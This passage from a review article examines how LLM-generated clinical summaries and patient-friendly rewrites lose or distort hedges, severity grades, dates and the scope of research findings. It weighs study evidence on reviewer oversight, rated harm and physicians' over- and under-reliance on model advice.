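| Structured summary | 195 words | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| Distilled summary | 87 words | 0.900 | 0.873 |

The summaries preserved most of the information that the models needed, but Phi-4's error rate more than doubled with the distilled ones. It ranked the wrong patient higher in 5.9% of pairs with full notes and in 12.7% with distilled summaries. The abstract describes the distilled summaries as about 20 times smaller, but a reduction from 412 to 87 words makes them only about five times shorter.

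An LLM judge rated the distilled summaries as the most factually reliable, but they were the least useful for the prediction. Two clinicians preferred the one-step summary to the distilled one in nine of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in making decisions. A short text has less room for false statements, but also for facts that a later reader may need.

The three formats differed in length, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of format from that of length. It also used a model trained on each type of text to read the summaries, whereas a doctor may see several styles of summary in one day. Predicting heart failure tests only whether a summary keeps the facts relevant to that diagnosis, and a summary could keep all of them but omit a penicillin allergy.

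## Words for certainty and severity in summaries

The two summaries of the 82-year-old woman left out different facts, but every fact they included was accurate. Summaries can also alter the facts they include. If a doctor writes "possible pneumonia" and the model shortens this to "pneumonia", the next doctor may stop looking for other causes of the cough.

A difference of style becomes a difference of fact when a clinician could reasonably act differently on the new wording. Four kinds of edit can have this effect:

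| Edit | In the source | In the summary | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge dropped or added | "Possible pneumonia" | "Pneumonia" | The search for another cause ends |
| A grade changed | "Severe aortic stenosis" | "Moderate aortic stenosis" | A patient who needs a new heart valve goes on waiting |
| A time or a negation lost | "Took warfarin until 2021" | "Takes warfarin" | A surgeon delays an operation for fear of bleeding |
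| A finding widened | "Lowered blood sugar over 26 weeks in this trial" | "Is safe and effective" | A doctor prescribes the drug to patients unlike those in the trial |

Many changes to words for certainty or severity are harmless. "May represent pneumonia" and "possible pneumonia" lead to the same next step. *ReEvalMed* (2025), a study of how to evaluate medical reports, also accepts swaps between phrases that express similar uncertainty. It does not accept replacing "atelectasis" (the collapse of part of a lung) with "possible mass", which is more alarming despite the hedge, because the change could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

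Hedges are also useful in medical notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) describes how hedges record competing diagnoses, guide the next test and help doctors avoid settling on one explanation too early.

### How often certainty survives

*Possible or Definite?* tested whether models keep these hedges. The researchers took 1,200 documents from hospital discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. Software searched them for phrases that express certainty and linked each phrase to a condition, such as "cannot be excluded" to "pulmonary embolism" (a clot in the lung). This produced 9,184 pairs at five levels:

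| Level | Typical wording | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "denies" | 3,233 |
| Probable | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possible | "may be", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "equivocal" | 467 |
| Mentioned only as something to check | "rule out", "?" | 706 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b then wrote a handover summary for the next clinician and a plain-language version for the patient. Each task had a basic prompt and a "guarded" one, which also told the model to add nothing to the source and not to turn hedged statements into definite ones. The table gives averages across the three models. The first column of figures is a share of all pairs, and the others are shares of the pairs whose condition appeared in the output.

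| Task and prompt | Condition still mentioned | Same level of certainty | Made definite | Moved partly towards certainty | Made less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handover, basic | 52.9% | 44.4% | 39.3% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Handover, guarded | 63.2% | 60.4% | 25.8% | 4.4% | 1.8% |
| Plain language, basic | 42.5% | 36.8% | 43.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Plain language, guarded | 45.2% | 45.7% | 37.2% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

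With the basic prompts, the models raised certainty more than 20 times as often as they lowered it. An embedding-based similarity score barely reflected the problem, staying between 82% and 86.5% in every condition while the share of pairs that kept their level ranged from 34% to 63%.

The guarded prompt helped handover summaries much more than plain-language versions. In Claude's plain-language versions, the share of mentioned conditions that became definite fell from 45.0% to 40.1%, but Claude also mentioned more conditions. As a share of all pairs in the source, definite claims only went from 14.8% to 14.7%, so patients would have seen roughly as many of them as before.

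About 35% of the pairs are negations, and the paper gives no separate results for them, so we can't conclude that two in five hedges disappear. The paper also doesn't explain how the software judged certainty in the output. If it used the same list of phrases, it could have counted "You do not have pneumonia" as a definite claim that the patient has pneumonia, because "do not" isn't on the list. This would affect plain-language versions most, since a model writing for patients is unlikely to use "negative for" or "no evidence of".

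The benchmark also has no level for conditions that are definitely present, so it would not have caught a model that turned "pneumonia" into "possible pneumonia". As a result, the errors may look more one-sided than they are. The four outcomes in the table leave 7% to 16% of the mentioned conditions unaccounted for, depending on the model and task. Two of the researchers checked 891 pairs by hand and judged 82% of them correct on average. The words "possible" and "could be" appear in the lists for two different levels.

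### A direct comparison of sentences

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared sentences in pairs instead of assigning them fixed levels of certainty. They gave an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, an original sentence and its rewritten version without revealing which was which, and asked which one expressed more certainty. They presented each pair in both orders. In a check with 129 people, the judge's answers were closer to the group's average view than a typical participant's were, although the participants agreed only weakly with one another.

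Five models rewrote 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a hedge or similar marker. The models changed the certainty of 24–38% of sentences when paraphrasing them and 13–27% when simplifying them for patients. Four of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it, while Llama 3.3 70B lowered it more often. The one-sided pattern in *Possible or Definite?* is therefore probably real, but exaggerated.

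Larger and newer models were not reliably better. When paraphrasing the same kind of sentence, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 19.0% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 18.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 27.4%. The best result, 11.1%, came from GPT-5.4-mini, which also served as the judge. Belem and colleagues found the same order among the GPT models with a different scoring program, so it is less likely that GPT-5.4-mini did best because it favoured its own paraphrases.

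For whole reports, the rate was 2–5%. This is a share of all the matched sentences, many of which may contain no hedge, so the rate among hedged sentences could be higher. If one sentence in ten were hedged and every change affected a hedged sentence, 20–50% of the hedged sentences would have changed. The researchers had not validated the whole-report method against human judgements, and they describe its results as initial evidence.

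Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one paraphrase and of 40% after five. Certainty could rise in a similar way in a hospital if a model summarises a note, a doctor pastes the summary into the next note, and a model later summarises that one.

### When "severe" becomes "moderate"

Summaries also easily lose words for severity. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* changed terms in radiology reports, for example from "mild" to "severe", and checked whether the summaries changed accordingly. Even with GPT-5-mini, the best of six models, the check detected no sign of the change for 21.2% of descriptive terms such as "substantial" and 22.3% of terms for certainty.

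Some of these misses may come from the scoring. An LLM judge listed the differences between the two summaries, and software then searched the list for the altered term. If a summary expressed "substantial" as "large", the software could have missed a change that the patient would have seen. A short summary may also leave out a minor finding, which is an omission rather than a wrong grade.

In August and September 2024, six emergency physicians and four primary care physicians tried UC San Diego Health's chart-summary tool on real records in a test environment and commented on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues sorted the comments by theme. The physicians praised accurate or relevant content 71 times, reported missing information 46 times and confusing information 20 times, and pointed out a hallucination or error five times. One summary left out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney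 transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

These are counts of comments, not error rates. The true number of omissions may well be higher, because a physician has to know the record to notice what is missing. Kahl and colleagues also consider missing information harder to detect than hallucinations.

One of the five errors concerned aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The paper describes this error in two conflicting ways. Its discussion implies that the summary called a moderate stenosis severe, but according to the physician's comment, the cardiology visit had recorded "severe" and the summary gave "moderate". The comment is the more direct evidence, so the summary probably understated the severity of the disease.

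An error in either direction can affect the patient's care. Doctors usually monitor moderate stenosis with regular heart scans. Severe stenosis that causes breathlessness, chest pain or fainting is usually a reason to replace the valve, and without treatment it is often fatal within a few years. An emergency doctor who reads "moderate" when the stenosis is severe might look for another cause of the patient's fainting and send them home. If the summary wrongly gives "severe", the patient may face an unnecessary referral, or a surgeon may postpone an unrelated operation.

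According to the same comment, the summary also did not mention earlier heart scans that the doctor's note had reviewed, so a reader would have had no measurements to compare with the grade. If one of those scans had shown moderate stenosis, the error might have come from it, but the paper doesn't report what the scans showed.

### Dates and trends in cancer care

Errors about time can be just as hard to spot. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026) studied summaries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for clinicians from what patients enter in an app, such as symptoms, medication, weight and mood. Staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London rated some of them, mostly favourably, and an LLM judge scored 103 summaries.

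The judge gave 23 of the 103 summaries less than full marks for faithfulness to the data. The researchers read all 23 and found mostly subtle inaccuracies and unsupported inferences, with few outright inventions. One summary gave a weight of 93 kg when the patient had recorded a different figure. Others described symptoms as improving or resolved without enough evidence.

Another summary described a chemotherapy appointment as upcoming when the patient had already attended it. This could be dangerous, because fever soon after chemotherapy can be the first sign of a life-threatening infection. A clinician who thinks the patient hasn't had the treatment yet may respond to a fever less urgently.

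The figure of 23 is uncertain because the judge also made mistakes. In one published example, it marked down a summary for dating an assessment "Nov 21st" when the record had "Nov 21st, 2025". The paper is also inconsistent about the main cause of the low scores. It first attributes most of them to subtle inaccuracies, then concludes that the most common cause was failure to follow instructions, such as naming the patient in every sentence. All five authors work for Careology, the company behind the app. The examples are useful evidence of how such summaries go wrong, but the study gives no reliable estimate of how often they do.

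### Findings that grow beyond the research

Doctors also use models to summarise research, where the usual danger is a conclusion that covers more people or circumstances than the study did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three ways of widening a finding:

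- **Generic claims.** A result for a stated group becomes a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- **Present tense.** "The drug lowered" becomes "the drug lowers".
- **Recommendations.** A description of what happened becomes advice about what to do.

One trial found that weekly dulaglutide at two specified doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It left out the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week limit, and added a claim about safety that was not in the original conclusion.

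The next table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contained at least one widened claim. For the last column, the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
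| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse, and Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. The guarded prompt in *Possible or Definite?* may have worked better because it named the mistake to avoid. Similarly, Belem and colleagues found that, with scientific texts, only an explicit instruction to preserve certainty removed most of the bias towards overstatement. Even with that instruction, about 40% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty from the original.

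The models also widened claims more often than human experts who had summarised the same medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for physicians. The odds of a widened claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. For example, if 25% of the human summaries had contained such a claim, 62% of the models' summaries would have.

The measure is very strict about tense. A generic claim is in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too, so almost any widened conclusion also counts as a change of tense. In all eight conditions that Peters and Chin-Yee report for the four older models, the number of summaries that widened a conclusion equalled the number that moved from past to present. Writing "coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" where the study had "did not" therefore counts the same in the headline rates as making the unsupported safety claim about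 dulaglutide. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that some generalisations are justified and help readers, but they did not assess which ones the evidence supported.

Tests of newer models suggest that the problem persists. *Faithful by Design* (2026) assessed clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six criteria and found that all three models regularly made claims with no basis in the trial record. Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite or summarise 500 academic abstracts, and the models raised the certainty of claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most one-sided. Claude models had done best in the 2025 study, so good results for one version do not necessarily apply to another version or measure.

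The two studies also found different effects of temperature. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a widened claim were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty with greedy decoding than with sampling. The studies measured different things, but a hospital can't assume that a lower temperature will make summaries more cautious.

Overstatement can also begin in the source. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, used an LLM to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A model that summarises only the abstract may therefore overstate the study, even if it reports the abstract faithfully.

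### Plain language and uncertainty

The case for rewriting medical text in plain language is strong. Patients can now read their own radiology reports online, but most reports are far too technical for them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 38 studies. Patients and other lay readers rated their understanding of the original reports at 2.16 out of 5 on average, and of the simplified versions at 4.04. Simplification lowered the reading level by five to six US school grades. Clinicians found errors in 7.2% of the simplified reports and clinically significant errors in 0.9%, although the 0.9% figure comes from only two studies.

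Readers who say they understand a summary may still have misunderstood it. "You have pneumonia" is easier to grasp than a sentence about what an X-ray might mean, so readers could rate a version that wrongly drops the hedge above an accurate one. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* lists poorly conveyed uncertainty among the risks of simplification. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* tested 79 prompts for simplifying radiology findings. The chosen prompt asked for a fifth-grade reading level, and two radiologists judged its output accurate 85% of the time.

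Summaries can arguably leave out some hedges. Radiologists may qualify minor findings that need no action, and a patient who reads a list of things the scan "cannot exclude" may worry about all of them. But a summary should keep any hedge that affects what the patient needs to do next. Patients usually can't check a definite statement against the scan, and may skip a follow-up test if they think the diagnosis is settled.

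Keeping it need not make the text harder to read. The Flesch–Kincaid formula, which many of these studies use, estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

"You have pneumonia" has a reading grade of 5.2. "You may have pneumonia" scores 3.7, because the added word is short. Even "You may have pneumonia, but the X-ray could not show this for certain" scores only 4.9. The formula does not measure meaning, but these scores show that a model can keep the uncertainty and still reach a low reading grade.

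The experiments are consistent with this. Four of the five models tested by Belem and colleagues changed certainty less often when they simplified X-ray sentences for patients than when they paraphrased them. In *Possible or Definite?*, plain-language versions did worse than handover summaries, but that comparison involved a different task and may have been affected by the problem with "do not".

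Finer distinctions are harder to preserve. A summary can turn both "probable" and "possible" into "may", although a doctor might treat a probable diagnosis and order another test for a possible one. A model can avoid this by stating what the doctors know and what they still need to find out. "Cannot exclude pulmonary embolism" could become "The scan was not clear enough to tell whether you have a blood clot in your lung, so you may need another test." If the model wrote "The scan did not show a blood clot" instead, the patient might ignore new breathlessness that needed urgent care.

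## What varying text does to patient safety and clinicians' trust

A summary that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia" is a worse summary, but it harms a patient only if somebody relies on it. The argument that varying text endangers patients has four premises:

1. The texts that models write vary in ways that matter clinically.
2. Readers make different decisions when they read different versions.
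3. Reviewers don't catch the difference first.
4. Some patients come to harm as a result.

Variation harms a patient only when several conditions hold, and each condition removes some cases, so harm must be much rarer than variation. Suppose one summary in ten contains a serious error that another run would have avoided, and one such error in five would change a doctor's decision. Suppose reviewers miss half of these errors, and one in ten of the resulting decisions injures the patient. That makes one injury per 1,000 summaries, or 20 a year in a hospital that discharges 20,000 patients annually. These numbers are invented, but they show how harm can be rare even when variation is frequent, and still matter in a large hospital.

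The first premise has the most support. Landon and colleagues found that models reversed their own treatment advice, and Asgari and colleagues found that major omissions depended heavily on the prompt. One of the summaries Kahl and colleagues collected misstated the severity of a patient's heart-valve disease.

To test models' advice on patient care, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, specialists picked ten changes, such as an extra item in the medical history, that altered how the case looked but not what they would recommend. Every model did worse on the altered cases, although clinical tools that search medical sources before answering declined less than general-purpose models. Chance alone would probably have raised some models' scores and lowered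 others, so the irrelevant details very likely had a real effect. The altered cases are not strict paraphrases, however, because changes such as an extra diagnosis add new facts.

### How readers respond to a change of wording

Wording affects readers, at least when a person wrote the text. In *Do Words Matter?*, Goddu, O'Conor and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 413 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) to read one of two notes about an invented patient, a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. One note was neutral and the other used stigmatising language. *When Words Shape Care* reports that the stigmatising note called him a "sickler". *Beyond Words* points out a subtler contrast between arriving "with 10/10 pain" and "stating he has 10/10 pain", the second of which makes the pain sound doubtful.

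Readers of the neutral note averaged 25.1 on an attitude scale from 7 to 35, and readers of the stigmatising note averaged 20.3. Residents also chose less intensive pain treatment after reading the stigmatising note, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 after the neutral note. The original abstract gave slightly different figures, which *Correction to: Do Words Matter?* (2019) corrected. The gap in treatment is 12% of the scale's range, so the effect was moderate, but the patient's illness was the same in both notes.

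*When Words Shape Care* describes a similar result from another experiment. Mental health professionals were more likely to recommend punitive measures for "substance abusers" than for people with "substance use disorders".

Neutral wording can also change a decision. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiotherapy. Some read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. "Ninety of 100 patients survive the operation" means the same as "ten of 100 patients die from it", but all three groups, including the physicians, found surgery considerably more attractive when the figures were about living. Surgery was also more attractive when the figures were given as life expectancy instead of cumulative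 probabilities. A model that summarises a trial for a patient has to use one of these forms, and may use a different one the next time.

The direction of such effects is hard to predict, so it would be unwise to assume that a more optimistic summary always leads to more cautious care, or always to less. In the classic framing experiments, people avoid risk when a problem is about gains and accept it when it is about losses. Here the positive wording favoured surgery, which carries the greater immediate risk. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) calls this a reverse pattern and looks for its cause in details of the task, such as how the problem was formulated.

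Readers may also disagree about what a hedge means. Clinicians sometimes attach considerably different probabilities to the same expression. In the survey *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, however, radiologists and emergency physicians largely agreed on 17 of 18 phrases. The exception was "compatible with", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability. If doctors elsewhere agree as well as this, replacing a hedge with a close synonym should do little harm, but deleting it changes the probability the reader infers. Mityul, Gilcrease-Garcia and colleagues (2017) asked patients and radiologists how likely it was that a cancer had spread, given phrases such as "likely represents" and "cannot exclude". As the title of their paper, *Interpretive differences between patients and radiologists regarding the diagnostic confidence*, indicates, the two groups interpreted the phrases differently.

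None of the readers in these experiments saw text written by a language model, so it is uncertain whether the results apply to such text. Goddu and colleagues' notes differed in many places, all in the same direction, whereas two runs of a model usually differ in a few places and in no consistent direction. The participants also made decisions about invented patients, or about themselves in an invented situation, while a doctor at the bedside has other information. The survey by Griebenow and colleagues, in which doctors would treat far fewer patients after a weak recommendation than after a strong one, is closer to what models do, because only the strength of the recommendation differed. The second premise is therefore plausible for changes in strength, severity and certainty, but much less so for changes in style alone.

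### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Hospitals usually expect a clinician to check a model's draft before it enters the record. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works using 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone Health from December 2023. Each stay already had a physician's account of the patient's treatment, and a tool built into the record system used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write a second one.

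Ten residents then edited the texts without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read the patient's record and three minutes to improve each text. These are the averages:

| | AI drafts | Physicians' drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed in total | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
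| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |

Small and colleagues conclude that the AI drafts were of higher quality because they needed less editing. Residents edited a clearly smaller share of the text in the AI drafts, partly because those drafts were longer, but the difference in total characters changed was not statistically significant. Almost all of that difference comes from text that residents added to the physicians' drafts. The AI drafts were probably more complete, which is an advantage, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of accuracy because residents don't edit errors they overlook.

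The errors that remained support this concern. Eight senior hospital doctors, who also did not know the source of each text, compared the edited pairs and gave 200 ratings. For invented or erroneous content, they saw no difference in 129 ratings, favoured the physicians' text in 52 and favoured the AI text in 19. In 43 of the 52, they rated the physicians' text only slightly better, so most of the additional errors seem to have been minor. The doctors rated the edited AI texts as more complete, and the overall scores did not differ significantly.

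This is the most direct evidence that review lets errors through, but the senior doctors rated only the edited texts, so nobody knows how many errors the drafts contained or what share the residents removed. The senior doctors also compared pairs of texts rather than counting errors, and two doctors who rated the same pair gave exactly the same rating only 26–47% of the time, depending on the criterion.

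The study conditions may have made review seem less effective than it is in practice. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may have been too little to detect subtle errors. A doctor who has treated the patient for a week would notice more. But a doctor at the end of a shift may not spend ten minutes on the record, and these residents knew they were supposed to look for faults.

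Some errors came from the tool's design. The models could not read all the notes from a long stay at once, so the tool summarised each note, combined the results into daily summaries, then summarised the changes from day to day. Small and colleagues report that these summaries of summaries often put events in the wrong order. Newer models can read much more text, and the tool now links statements to the notes they came from. Some of the researchers work for Epic, which makes the record system.

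The reviewer's experience may matter more than who or what wrote the draft. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked with this draft removed the false entry, and the least experienced one left it in. A single error can't establish an error rate or an effect of experience. The audit also found six omissions, but when the physicians wrote notes on the same patients by hand, they left out the same items in 21 of 36 cases, so many of the omitted facts may have been unimportant.

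*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined changes to notes that software had drafted from recorded consultations, and found that clinicians frequently revised names, doses and details of tests. Because missed errors leave no edits, such a study shows only the errors that clinicians noticed.

A reviewer can see a wrong dose on the page, but differences in what a summary includes and emphasizes are much harder to review because the reviewer sees only one version. A doctor who checked the reassuring summary of the 82-year-old woman against her record would find every sentence correct. To notice that it left out her two earlier falls, the doctor would have to read the full record, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

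### How much harm the errors could do

Several groups have asked doctors to rate how much harm a model's errors could cause. Two studies from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used a scale from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (death), with 4 meaning permanent harm. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared summaries written by physicians with those written by a model. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, examined summaries of 100 emergency visits. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, rated the notes that go with a patient from the emergency department to a ward.

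The fourth study followed a tool in actual use. From August to October 2025, MedAgentBrief, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted a summary every night for each patient in one unit at Stanford. The team's conference abstract, *MedAgentBrief*, reports that 11 physicians used the draft for 219 of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 drafts.

| Study | Errors in the AI text | Rated potential for harm |
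|---|---|---|
| *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* | 2.91 per summary (physicians: 1.82) | 0.84 out of 7 per summary (physicians: 0.36) |
| Williams and colleagues, results for GPT-4 | At least one in 67% of summaries | 0.57 out of 7 per error |
| Hartman and colleagues | Not counted per note | Second-worst of five levels in 7.3% of ratings (physicians: 0.7%), never the worst |
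| *MedAgentBrief* | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% | None in 88% of drafts, moderate in 1% |

Harm ratings are low in all four studies, which is considerable evidence against AI summaries commonly endangering patients. The comparisons with physicians are less favourable. In the UCSF discharge study, the average error was about as harmful in the model's summaries as in physicians' (1.35 and 1.34), but the model made 60% more errors. Only one AI summary, and no physician's summary, had an overall harm rating of 4 or higher.

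Hartman and colleagues' ratings describe a worst case, in which the AI note replaces the physician's and nobody corrects it. Incomplete information reached the second-worst safety level in 8.7% of ratings for the AI notes and none for the physicians' notes. Missing facts and faulty reasoning were more dangerous than hallucinations, which get the most attention but posed mild risk or none. The system used a small version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, and some of the researchers were staff of a company, Abstractive Health.

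An average can hide the few errors that matter most. Williams and colleagues found three errors rated 4 or higher. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Another summary left out that the hospital had activated its emergency procedure for stroke, and a third left out the measured pressure in a patient's eye.

The vertigo error probably came from how the test records were prepared. Software had removed identifying details from them, along with some medical words, and GPT-4 filled in one of the gaps. Filling such gaps was the most common type of hallucination in the study, with 15 cases. It should be much rarer in a hospital that gives the model the full record.

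Harm ratings also depend on who gives them. One physician rated all the errors in the emergency summaries after the main study ended. One summary omitted a patient's possible overdose of Tylenol, a painkiller that can destroy the liver. Since that omission is not among the three worst errors, it must have received a rating of 3 or less. That may be right, for example if a blood test had ruled out an overdose, but another physician might have rated it much higher. At Stanford, a physician rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, two investigators then reviewed the case and decided it posed no risk.

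Stanford University (2026) describes the pilot's summaries as safe, which is a stronger conclusion than 100 voluntary ratings allow. Physicians rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used but only 12 of the 165 they did not use. If they rejected some drafts because of errors, the sample is too favourable. Chance also leaves room for rare harm. When a random sample of 100 contains no case of severe harm, the highest true rate $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result comes from

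$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05$$

which gives a $p$ of about 3%. The true rate is probably far lower, but it would take a much larger study to show it.

Advice on treatment looks more dangerous than summaries. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These figures assume that a clinician treats the answer as complete and follows it. The scoring was also strict, since actions implied but not stated in the answer often counted as missing. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so a doctor without quick access to a specialist could be better off with a fallible model than with no advice.

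### What one summary per patient can show

Most of these studies summarised each record once with each model. Their results are still useful, because the average rating includes the harm from run-to-run variation at the settings the researchers used. If a model writes a dangerous summary in 2% of runs, a study with one run for each of 1,000 patients should find about 20 dangerous summaries, whichever patients they affect.

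Only repeated runs on the same records can show where the harm comes from. If one run per patient produces 20 dangerous summaries among 1,000, the model could be failing every time on 20 difficult records, or one time in 50 on every record. In the first case, a hospital could identify the difficult records and have a doctor summarise them. In the second, any record could get a dangerous summary, but a second run would usually avoid the error.

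Williams and colleagues also used the same short instruction for every patient and set the temperature to zero, so we can't use their average to predict what would happen if a hospital reworded the instruction or used a higher temperature.

MedAgentBrief came closer to a repeated test, because it produced 1,274 drafts for 384 stays, or about three per patient. But each new draft could draw on more notes, so a change between two nights could reflect a change in the patient. The abstract reports harm, errors, use, time and physicians' well-being, but not agreement between successive drafts. According to the study, as quoted by TechTarget, some omissions involved "incomplete conveyance of diagnostic uncertainty or competing diagnoses". These omissions, in a current clinical tool, are the kind of loss described in the previous section.

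None of these studies links an injury to inconsistent wording. Incident reports are also poorly suited to detecting such a link, because the person who files a report has normally seen only one output and can report only that it was wrong. To show that wording or chance was responsible, an investigator would need the exact prompt, model version and settings, and would have to run the prompt many times, with and without the change of wording. A hospital that doesn't keep this information could record such an incident as an ordinary error, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that the harm doesn't occur.

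The fourth premise remains the least certain. The errors could harm patients, a few of them seriously, but the ratings measure potential harm, mostly from text that no one used for treatment. They also can't distinguish potential harm due to variation from potential harm due to mistakes the model would make every time.

### Too much trust and too little

The risk also depends on how much clinicians rely on a model. Those who rely on it too much accept its errors. This problem is called automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. Clinicians who rely on a model too little lose the benefit of its correct advice.

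*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the recommendations.

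Physicians who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The second group received correct recommendations for half of its cases. If scores on those cases were unaffected, the flawed recommendations lowered scores on the other half by about 28 points.

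This is strong evidence that a model's errors reach physicians' decisions, even when the physicians have had training and are free to ignore the model. It doesn't measure how much the wrong advice harmed their decisions compared with using no AI, because the comparison group received correct advice. Suppose physicians working alone would score 75% on a case, correct advice raises this to 90%, and wrong advice lowers it to 65%. Of the 25-point difference between correct and wrong advice, 10 points are harm from the wrong advice and 15 are help the physicians didn't get. A third group without AI would have separated the two effects.

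Wu and colleagues found the opposite problem in a trial of 101 US physicians. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. AI assistance improved the plans, but the assisted physicians still scored below leading models working alone. The chat transcripts showed that physicians often left out appropriate recommendations from GPT-5.4. If they had included everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than both their actual scores and the model's.

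This doesn't necessarily mean that the physicians distrusted the model. Wu and colleagues suggest that physicians may not have thought counselling and follow-up belonged in such a plan, even though the instructions asked for a comprehensive one. Some physicians with access to GPT-5.4 also didn't use it. The two trials' results are compatible, because a physician may adopt a wrong diagnosis that the model states confidently and still skip a sensible but tedious suggestion about follow-up.

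Physicians may also misjudge how well a tool performs. TechTarget reports that in the Stanford pilot, more than 65% of physicians thought the drafts saved time, and nearly a third estimated a saving of more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving was at most a few minutes and not statistically significant. If physicians can misjudge how long their own work takes, they are unlikely to judge a model's consistency well from memory.

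### What happens when a clinician asks twice

Inconsistency can affect a clinician's trust only if the clinician sees it. In Wu and colleagues' trial, physicians who used the model averaged 1.8 exchanges with it per case, and some of these would have been follow-up questions. Few physicians can have asked the same question twice. A physician who sees only one fluent answer can't tell that asking again would have produced a different one, and so can trust an inconsistent model as much as a consistent one.

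A contradiction that the clinician sees could be useful. If a model advises restarting apixaban in one answer and waiting in the next, the doctor learns that the case is difficult for the model, and perhaps for doctors too, and can check the guidelines or call a colleague. But the doctor may instead choose the answer that fits an existing suspicion and count it as support, or stop using the model even for questions it answers reliably. The trials described here do not establish which reaction is most common, because they did not show physicians contradictory answers from one model.

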